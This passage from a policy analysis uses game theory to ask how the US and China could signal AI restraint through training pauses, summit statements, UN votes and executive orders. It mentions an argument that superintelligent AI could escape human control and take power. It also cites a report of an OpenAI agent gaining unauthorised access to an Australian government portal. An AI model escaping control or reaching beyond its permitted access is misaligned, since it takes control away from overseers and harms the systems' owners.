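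where π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is a cost that the attacker pays either way. Take I = 5 and D = 1,000. At a 95% chance of success the prize would have to be worth about 58. At 99% it would have to be worth about 15. An aggressive A that values dominance at 30 would strike only if it were at least 97.6% sure. In the paper's own model of the race to AGI this brake disappears, because the first country to succeed dominates the other in every domain and has no second strike to fear. Its gloomy view of the race depends heavily on that point.

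People who doubt that such dominance is possible mostly argue that an attacker could not be nearly certain of success. Two guests of the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, or a cyberattack on the enemy's command system, against the real target. They thought a 95% effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, it would leave 30. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, but the networks that link leaders to their weapons are more exposed. The guests considered cyberattack the most plausible way to paralyse a nuclear response.

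Fearon is also sceptical. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that countermeasures could thwart attempts to find hidden submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly.

Those who expect AI to give a decisive advantage base their argument on speed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents, if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, worry in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI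 could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten, and that a country with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. Long construction times make that worse. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. The class should serve until late in the century.

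The two camps are partly talking about different situations. The sceptics' case is stronger for a sudden strike on the arsenal of a rival that is keeping up, while the other side's is stronger when the rival has fallen years behind. Both arguments are forecasts. Patell and Guest support their doubts with an unpublished analysis by Coates, which finds that the technical conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely.

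Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligent AI could escape human control, in which case the AI would hold power instead of the country that won the race. A government that took this risk seriously would value the lead less and would be easier to hold to a promise. They also find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### How certain the rival would be

The most pessimistic results in the model assume that B knows A will get a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest reply that a real adversary has reason to doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy its rivals' independence. These doubts make reassurance easier, because it only has to keep the adversary's fear below the level at which it would attack.

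In another invented example, Beijing puts the three chances at 60%, 50% and 90%, so the danger is 27%, just over the 25% it can bear. An American signal that lowers the last figure from 90% to 80% brings the danger down to 24%. By Bayes' theorem, an act only 2.25 times as likely from a restrainer as from a racer would do that, and this is a far weaker signal than one that separates the types completely. Beijing may also expect the American lead to be temporary, in which case the promise has to last only until Beijing catches up.

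Uncertainty can also make war more likely. AI is harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could reach different conclusions about who is stronger and each believe it would win a war. Even a groundless fear of a first strike might make a state quick to attack in a crisis. Experts in China have already written that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). American officials are also unsure. When Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders, "deep technical uncertainty" was a central theme. Segal adds in *The AI Balance of Power* that the companies know best what the models can do, so a foreign government has even less to go on.

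The comfort that doubt provides may not last. In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Rendall and colleagues say one reason not to expect a preventive war is that policymakers may, for now, dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Beijing would then be much surer of the first two things on Patell and Guest's list, and Washington would have to rely almost entirely on the third to reassure it.

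### Two senders, and a pause that eats into the lead

The game has one sender and one receiver, and Patell and Guest leave restraint by both sides to future research. In reality China also builds frontier AI, so it can respond to an unconvincing signal by racing harder instead of going to war. That makes Washington's task harder, because China would lose much less from a faster race than from a war, say 2 points instead of 10. If racing would protect it equally well, China would slow down only when the chance of an American betrayal was below 2/40, or 5%. A signal could therefore prevent an attack and still be far too weak to bring about a slowdown.

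The model also fits a training pause badly because A obtains its decisive lead whatever signal it sends, whereas a pause uses up some of that lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and progresses both through its own research and by learning from the leader. When the leader pauses, the follower has less and less left to learn, so in this scenario it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A racer in the leader's position could pause for six months and still be ahead, but not for more than a year.

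In the example at the start of this section, raising the prize from 8 to 20 left the racer's cost of delay at 2 points a month. But if the prize depends on the lead, and each month of pause shrinks the lead, that cost should rise with the prize. If it rose in proportion, to 5 points a month, a racer would again stop copying at 4 months, and a six-month pause would again separate the types. So a bigger prize defeats a pause as a signal only to the extent that a racer can pause without endangering the prize.

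Gan's results give a suspicious receiver some reason to doubt that a slowdown is costly. At full speed the leader uses half of its compute to make models more capable, yet it needs only about 0.9% to avoid ever being overtaken. What looks like a drastic slowdown could therefore shrink the lead without ending it. Even if the leader stopped for 36 months while the follower secretly raced past it, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts, in month 39.6, because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. A country with that much more compute gives up little by pausing if the prize goes to whoever gets there first, but a great deal if even a temporary lead is worth having, for example as a weapon. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not as estimates of either country's position.

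A successful pause would also sacrifice less of the US lead than it might seem to beforehand. If China slowed down in response, the gap between the two countries would stop closing, and an American government intent on racing would keep whatever lead it had left. The pause puts that lead at risk only in the months before China responds. The longer Washington keeps pausing during those months, the more Beijing can learn about its intentions, but the harder it becomes for a government that genuinely wants restraint to continue.

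## Summit statements between the two leaders

A country in the AI race would lose part of its lead by pausing training for six months, but almost nothing by signing a summit statement. Joint statements on AI by the American and Chinese presidents are therefore usually cheap talk, even though no one in either country can speak with more authority. The five meetings between 2024 and 2026 show when such statements can still matter.

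### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. American officials had told reporters beforehand that US technology policy was not up for negotiation. Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI", including by China. China's Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI.

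Neither side gave anything up, and a government intent on racing would have attended the talks as readily as one intent on restraint. Each government could at least see from the other's choice of delegates what sort of conversation the other wanted. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Foreign Ministry included the same commitment in its account. Both governments also wrote that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

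There is a strong case that the summit statement on human control of nuclear weapons required neither government to give anything up. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. China's leaders keep tight control of their arsenal, and a machine that could launch missiles would weaken that control. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that both governments were announcing what they already wanted, and that a government intent on winning an AI race would have agreed to the same statement.

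But Beijing took a long time to agree to the sentence, which is odd if agreeing required no sacrifice. An American arms-control official had publicly asked China and Russia for such a declaration in May 2024. In July, China suspended arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. By agreeing to the sentence in November, Xi showed he would set that quarrel aside for at least one nuclear question. This was modest evidence that Beijing was willing to talk, but almost no evidence of how fast it planned to develop AI.

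### When cheap talk helps

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin judge whether a costless message deserves belief by asking whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. A ship's captain who radios that he will pass on the right has no reason to lie, because a lie could sink his own ship. A government that had secretly automated its nuclear launches would usually still want its rival to believe that people were in charge, so the Lima sentence is poor evidence about hidden systems.

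Cheap talk can also help by telling two governments what to expect of each other. Suppose each must decide whether to let AI launch conventional strikes without a person's approval. With invented numbers, one government's payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps people in charge | 4 | 0 |
| It automates | 3 | 2 |

A government that keeps people in charge alone gets 0 because its rival can strike faster. If both automate, a false alarm could start a war before anyone intervened. Both governments would prefer that they both keep people in charge, but each will do so only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will too. If each puts that chance at 60%, keeping people in charge is worth 2.4 and automating 2.6, so both automate. At 70%, the figures are 2.8 and 2.7, so both keep people in charge. By the rule for updating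 beliefs described earlier, a statement that is about 1.6 times as likely to come from a government that will keep its word as from one that won't would raise the estimate from 60% to about 70%, which is enough to change the outcome.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 to relying on talk in games like this. A government that plans to automate gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival keeps people in charge, so it would promise restraint too. The promise therefore should not make the rival any more confident that it will follow through. The reply is that two governments may both want the better outcome and doubt only whether the other expects it. A joint statement can remove that doubt.

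Experiments support both sides to some extent. Gary Charness (2000) found that people mostly kept to such announcements when they made them before choosing what to do. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) found that talk helped less when the payoffs had the structure Aumann described. The participants played for small sums of money, and governments have much more to lose by trusting the wrong partner.

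A published statement can also make an open breach more damaging to the government responsible. Both governments put the Lima commitment in writing, so other countries could quote it against either one if it announced an automated launch system. They could not do this if the breach went undetected.

A joint statement can help two governments coordinate on restraint if each prefers to hold back when the other does, but not if they are racing for a decisive lead. If the 3 in the table is changed to 5, a government does best by moving ahead while its rival holds back. It will then race even if it is certain of the rival's restraint, so the statement gives it no reason to slow down.

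### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May announced that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". On AI, they agreed only to talk, and neither accepted a limit on its models.

Analysts on the two sides assessed the summit differently. Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai (2026) judged that it had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* was less optimistic. Its analysis of the new Board of Trade, a joint body for trade in "non-sensitive goods", suggested that the two governments were leaving AI, advanced chips and military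 technology "outside the room". Concessions on those subjects would be costly signals.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two written accounts, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and a White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted almost word for word.

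| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
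| Term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

The difference in names does little harm in itself, because the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But Trump's officials claimed an agreement on wording that their Chinese counterparts did not follow in their own list. This is a reason to be careful with either government's claims about what the other accepted.

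A larger disagreement concerns wording that both governments published. In September they based their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi then explained that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a Chinese-sponsored supplement to the Los Angeles Times. If Trump had promised that, he would have renounced the decisive lead that Beijing fears. The White House published no such definition, and in November Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race. Each government could therefore accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other did not think it had made.

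At the White House, Xi also called for the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. China would gain from looser American controls whether it meant to race or to hold back, so his appeal is little evidence of which it intends.

The incident channel could be more useful than the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

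Even a perfect channel would carry cheap talk, since an American government that had ordered the intrusion would also call it an accident once China discovered it. A warning sent before China noticed anything would be better evidence, because an attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending it. Even an honest sender would reveal weaknesses in its companies' models by warning early. Agreeing to set up the channel exposed neither government to these losses. A government faces them only when it has an embarrassing incident and has to decide whether to report it.

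### Whether the dialogue has met

Both governments referred in September to the "next exchange", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) referred to a "next round", so they seem to have considered an earlier meeting part of the same series. The best candidate is the weekend of 19 and 20 September, when Bessent pressed for the channel during trade talks with Chinese officials. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

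The public record of the November meeting is less clear. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The next day, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that he had declared the dialogue launched. The Korea Times had suggested that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting, in which case it took place when Trump and Xi met on 19 November. As of early December, there is no public account of a separate November session between officials or AI experts, and no published list of delegates, though such a session may have taken place quietly.

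There is also no public evidence that the incident channel works. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had found in September that it was also unclear which incidents would count.

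A communication channel can fail even when the equipment works, because one side can refuse to use it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. The problem was still unresolved in September 2026, when the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

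### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent announced the most specific new understanding on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither that report nor the fuller summary in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa mentions military decisions, though 24 Chasa reports that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. No written American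 statement of the military understanding has surfaced either. The White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for comment on it, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

Bessent's wording leaves the scope open. He spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The widest version would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the narrowest would let a general approve an offensive and leave thousands of individual strikes to software. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed on at least minimal limits for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026), published by the Hong Kong site HK01.

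Neither side visibly gave anything up. A Pentagon directive from 2012 already required designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Frudd reports would expand the military's use of AI and drones. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls four days earlier. So a Chinese analyst has little reason to treat the understanding as evidence that Washington would slow down.

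It could still help in the narrower way that the Lima statement did, if both militaries would prefer to keep people in charge of major operations and each needs to know that the other expects it. But after Lima, both governments published the same commitment. Here, Chinese commanders who read only Xinhua would not know that Xi had accepted a rule about military operations, and if China broke the rule, Beijing could deny having agreed to it.

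Chinese commentators mostly value the meetings for what officials might do afterwards. A China Economic Net commentary (2026) called the AI dialogue a new standing platform that could reduce misjudgment. After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, wanted Washington to take concrete steps to address the new chip rules. In September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said American analysts similarly hoped the new working groups would keep disputes from escalating.

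The easiest improvement would be for both governments to publish the same text of the Shenzhen understanding, including a definition of "major military operation." A law would be harder to abandon than the understanding. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment as the American military adopts AI, but Congress has passed neither.

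## Co-sponsored UN resolutions and summit declarations

Washington and Beijing published no common text after Shenzhen, but in 2024 each co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had drafted. The Assembly adopted the US draft as resolution 78/265 on 21 March and the Chinese draft as resolution 78/311 on 1 July. Such resolutions are not binding, though VOA (2024) noted that they reflect the political consensus of the world's governments.

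### What the two resolutions ask for

The American-drafted UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) encourages governments to have AI systems tested before release, invest in safeguards, let users report faults and promote labels on AI-generated content. Most of this applies only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. In the strongest passage, the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Because that passage concerns the use of AI systems, a company could comply with it fully and still train models of any size.

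China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), aims to help poorer countries get the equipment, skills and knowledge to use AI. It encourages richer countries to train people, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves each country free to refuse. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase Beijing soon used against Washington.

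Both resolutions leave out military AI. The American resolution defines the systems it covers as non-military, and the Chinese one states that it "does not touch" military development or use. Neither limits the size of models, requires a licence to train one or provides for inspections. Apart from a passing mention of "advanced" systems, the American resolution does not distinguish frontier models from other software that uses AI. The Assembly also wanted more AI, writing in March that safety standards should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and in July that capacity-building should accelerate innovation.

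### What co-sponsoring cost each side

Neither government had to co-sponsor the other's text. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, meaning no state asked for a vote, so a government with doubts could stay silent and let a resolution pass. Russia did this in March, and UN General Assembly records do not list it among the 123 sponsors of the American text. India sponsored the American text but is not on the Assembly's list of more than 140 sponsors of the Chinese one.

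China was also slow to co-sponsor the resolution. It was not among the 55 countries that put forward the draft on 11 March. Three days later, it was still missing from the list in the United Nations' *Security Council Media Stakeout by Linda Thomas-Greenfield* (2024), where the American ambassador spoke to reporters about the draft on behalf of more than 50 countries and the European Union. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Thomas-Greenfield had been trying to win Beijing's support since December. Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024) reports more than 40 hours of negotiations and "lots of heated conversations" with rivals including China.

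The best case for taking the exchange seriously is that China gave the United States a diplomatic success in March without knowing whether Washington would reciprocate, which it did in July. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its "positive role", ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. The sequence resembles the limited first concessions in Kydd's reassurance game.

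In Kydd's game, however, the first concession reassures only if it is too large for an untrustworthy state to make. China's leaders accepted language on human rights that critics could quote against its surveillance systems, which may explain some of the heated conversations. But that language would embarrass China equally whether it planned to hold back on frontier AI or to race. Accepting it therefore does not reveal China's plans, just as a degree in Spence's model does not reveal ability when everyone finds it equally hard to earn.

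The United States gave up even less by backing China's resolution. On 21 June 2024, ten days before the vote, the Treasury Department had proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. On the day of the vote, Fu said the proposal failed to foster the inclusive business environment that the resolution called for. The Treasury issued its final rule in October anyway. Washington had endorsed a principle that Beijing thought it was violating, and the only visible penalty was criticism that China would probably have voiced even without the resolution.

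Both governments also had reasons to co-sponsor that had nothing to do with restraint, since even a government racing for AI supremacy would want the support of 140 countries. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) presented the American resolution as part of President Biden's effort to restore American leadership at the UN. China wanted to speak for developing countries. Bloomberg (2024) called the July resolution "largely symbolic" and the latest round in a tug of war over AI supremacy.

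The exchange showed that the two governments could still cooperate on AI while their direct talks were stalled after one meeting in Geneva. It gives almost no evidence that either would train fewer or smaller models.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

If co-sponsorship had shown a lasting willingness to cooperate, both countries should have kept signing similar texts, but their record is mixed. The table lists UN votes as for, against and abstaining.

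| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (152–4–11) | For | Abstained |
| May 2024 | Ministerial statement on AI safety, Seoul | Signed | Did not sign |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for military AI, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
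| December 2024 | UN resolution on military AI (159–2–5) | For | For |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Refused | Signed |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (164–6–7) | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (118–9–44) | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Military AI declaration, A Coruña | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | UN vote appointing the scientific panel (117–2–2) | Against | For |
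| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley Declaration addresses frontier AI more directly than any other text both countries signed. Its signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, but accepted no limits. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. China was not part of that agreement, but its absence does not show that Beijing objected to testing, because Britain had reserved the session for like-minded governments.

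The Seoul summit of May 2024 offers better evidence, because China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement. The statement included a plan to define thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. A developer that crossed such a threshold might one day have to stop. An American analyst could reasonably suspect that Beijing disliked this prospect, though it may equally have disliked joining a process that Western governments had designed.

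China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in the site's annual essay contest, notes that the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement at the Paris summit of February 2025, which 61 countries and blocs supported. China was one of them. Vice President Vance had warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government gave a nearly opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

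A year later the Trump administration signed the New Delhi declaration, along with China and more than 80 other governments and organisations. The signatories called for secure and trustworthy AI and endorsed voluntary initiatives. American policy had not moved towards restraint in the meantime. The administration more likely signed because the declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI and contained little for Washington to object to.

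### Military and nuclear AI

Fu said in July 2024 that the UN should also take up military AI. That December, the United States and China both voted for a General Assembly resolution that asked governments for their views on the subject and called for little more than further discussion. Both countries have been warier of texts about what armies may do.

China did not join the roughly 60 countries, including the United States, that endorsed the blueprint in Seoul in September 2024. One of the blueprint's principles was that humans must remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi accepted that principle in Lima two months later, so his government had evidently objected to something else in the blueprint, or to the forum. China's refusal in September did not mean that Beijing wanted to automate its nuclear launches, at least as declared policy.

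The same warning applies to the American vote of December 2025 on a Mexican-led resolution about the risks of putting AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. The resolution urged nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. The United States voted against it and China abstained, although both had publicly agreed on human control of nuclear decisions a year earlier. Nuclear powers generally resist the General Assembly when it tries to tell them how to run their arsenals, so their votes are poor evidence of how they actually run them.

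The votes on autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and attack targets without a human choosing each one) allow a fairer comparison, because the Assembly considered similar texts under two American presidents. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and against in 2025, while China abstained both times. Beijing could learn from the change that the new administration was less willing to discuss limits on such weapons, but Washington learned almost nothing new about Beijing. The Russian site 72news.ru (2026) reported in November that states had put off UN discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028.

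### The scientific panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI's opportunities and risks, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. When it appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach by the UN, even though the experts can only summarise evidence and cannot set rules.

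The United States signed the New Delhi declaration later that month, despite having voted against the UN panel. The panel is a standing body whose findings could strengthen later calls for limits, whereas the declaration created nothing that could cause problems for its signatories. But the panel would not by itself slow a country racing to develop AI. The American vote is firm evidence that the administration did not want the UN involved in AI, but weaker evidence that it would refuse restraint in a deal with Beijing alone.

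The dispute resumed in November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) counts 47 abstentions and mentions objections from the United States and the European Union. Russian reports, including Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию* (2026), give 42 abstentions. The Nakanune.ru report also lists China among the supporters. The Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

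A vote like this one reveals little about whether a government intends to race, since the European Union objected even though it regulates AI more strictly than most governments. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции* (2026) reports that a Russian diplomat blamed Western resistance on passages about sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. Those passages would suit China, which wants access to American chips, whether or not it intends to race. Some Western governments may simply have been unwilling to support a Russian draft.

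### Why a refusal can reveal more than a signature

When nearly every government signs a text, a signature is weak evidence of restraint, but a refusal may be strong evidence against it. In the earlier example, 95% of restrainers and 90% of racers would sign a declaration, so an American signature raised China's estimate that the United States is a restrainer only from 20% to about 21%. Since 5% of restrainers and 10% of racers would refuse, a refusal should lower the estimate from 20% to about 11%.

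| What the United States does | Restrainers who would do it | Racers who would do it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Refuses | 5% | 10% | 11% |

Refusing also has drawbacks for a government, which gives up an easy chance to look responsible and may find itself nearly alone, as the United States did in the vote on the panel. A government that wanted to hide its plans to race would sign. A refusal is therefore a more credible signal of what a government wants than a signature, because few governments would pretend to dislike a harmless text.

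It is hard to tell what a refusing government dislikes. Suppose that many restrainers also distrust the UN or want stronger wording, as Britain did in Paris, so that 9% of them would refuse instead of 5%. A refusal would then lower the Chinese estimate only from 20% to about 18%. Official explanations help somewhat, since a complaint about limits on industry is more informative about racing than a complaint about the forum. A pattern of refusals helps more. Since 2025 the United States has refused a summit statement, two weapons resolutions and a scientific panel, and the administration's distrust of international rules could account for all of these refusals. In 2024 China refused only the two Seoul texts, both products of a process outside the UN, its preferred forum.

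A signature would be a stronger signal of restraint if the text called for something that a government racing to lead in AI would be very reluctant to give, such as notice of large training runs. The closest example is the Seoul ministerial statement, in which ministers planned work on risk thresholds, and China did not sign it. Neither government has yet had to decide whether to sign a declaration that would slow its own developers.

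## US executive orders and how quickly they are undone

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit began, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers of the largest models to report to the government, whereas the UN resolutions and summit declarations placed no obligations on companies. President Trump revoked the order 448 days later.

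### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies training or planning to train "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security. Each company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.

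Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

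Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican in the House, objected that the order "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, denied this. The order's text supports Khan, since a company that had filed its report could continue training without waiting for an answer.

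The US Department of Commerce sent AI companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. It later said that developers had reported their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their recent work and their plans for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the rule kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The comment period closed on 11 October, less than a month before the presidential election. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and Commerce had not finalized it when Biden left office. The January survey is the only round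 of compulsory reporting on the public record.

### How Beijing might have read it

The order's reporting requirement could serve either restraint or racing. The best reason for Beijing to see it as a step towards restraint is that a government has to know who is training what before it can limit anything. Another is that the order hurt Biden politically, because the opposition attacked him for it. But a government set on racing would want the same information, to find out which companies needed help. Commerce wrote in its proposed rule that the reports would show "whether action is necessary to stimulate development". Developers had to do some paperwork but lost no training time.

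China could see that companies had a duty to report but not what they reported, because the Commerce Department promised to keep their answers confidential. China also could not tell whether American officials would have stepped in if a report had alarmed them.

Chinese analysts would have found another part of the order less reassuring. Biden told Commerce to propose rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and make foreign resellers of those services check their customers' identities. He based this part on emergency powers against foreign hackers, as he explained to Congress in *House Document 118-75*. The section that required American firms to report on themselves therefore also called for rules that would make them report on Chinese users, which a government trying to win an AI race would want.

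Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of administrations that intended restraint and 50% of those that intended to race would have signed such an order. Analysts who had put the chance that the US administration intended restraint at 20% should then have raised it to about 26%.

### From "safe, secure" to "dominance"

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through a longer order that cancelled 78 of Biden's measures. A note in the US Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists the AI order at section 2(ggg). The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it.

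Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to find actions taken under Biden's order that hindered this policy and suspend or rescind them, and to produce an action plan within 180 days.

The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It covers innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The diplomatic part calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It says that some of these bodies have promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The State and Commerce Departments were to use America's position in these bodies to push for rules that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

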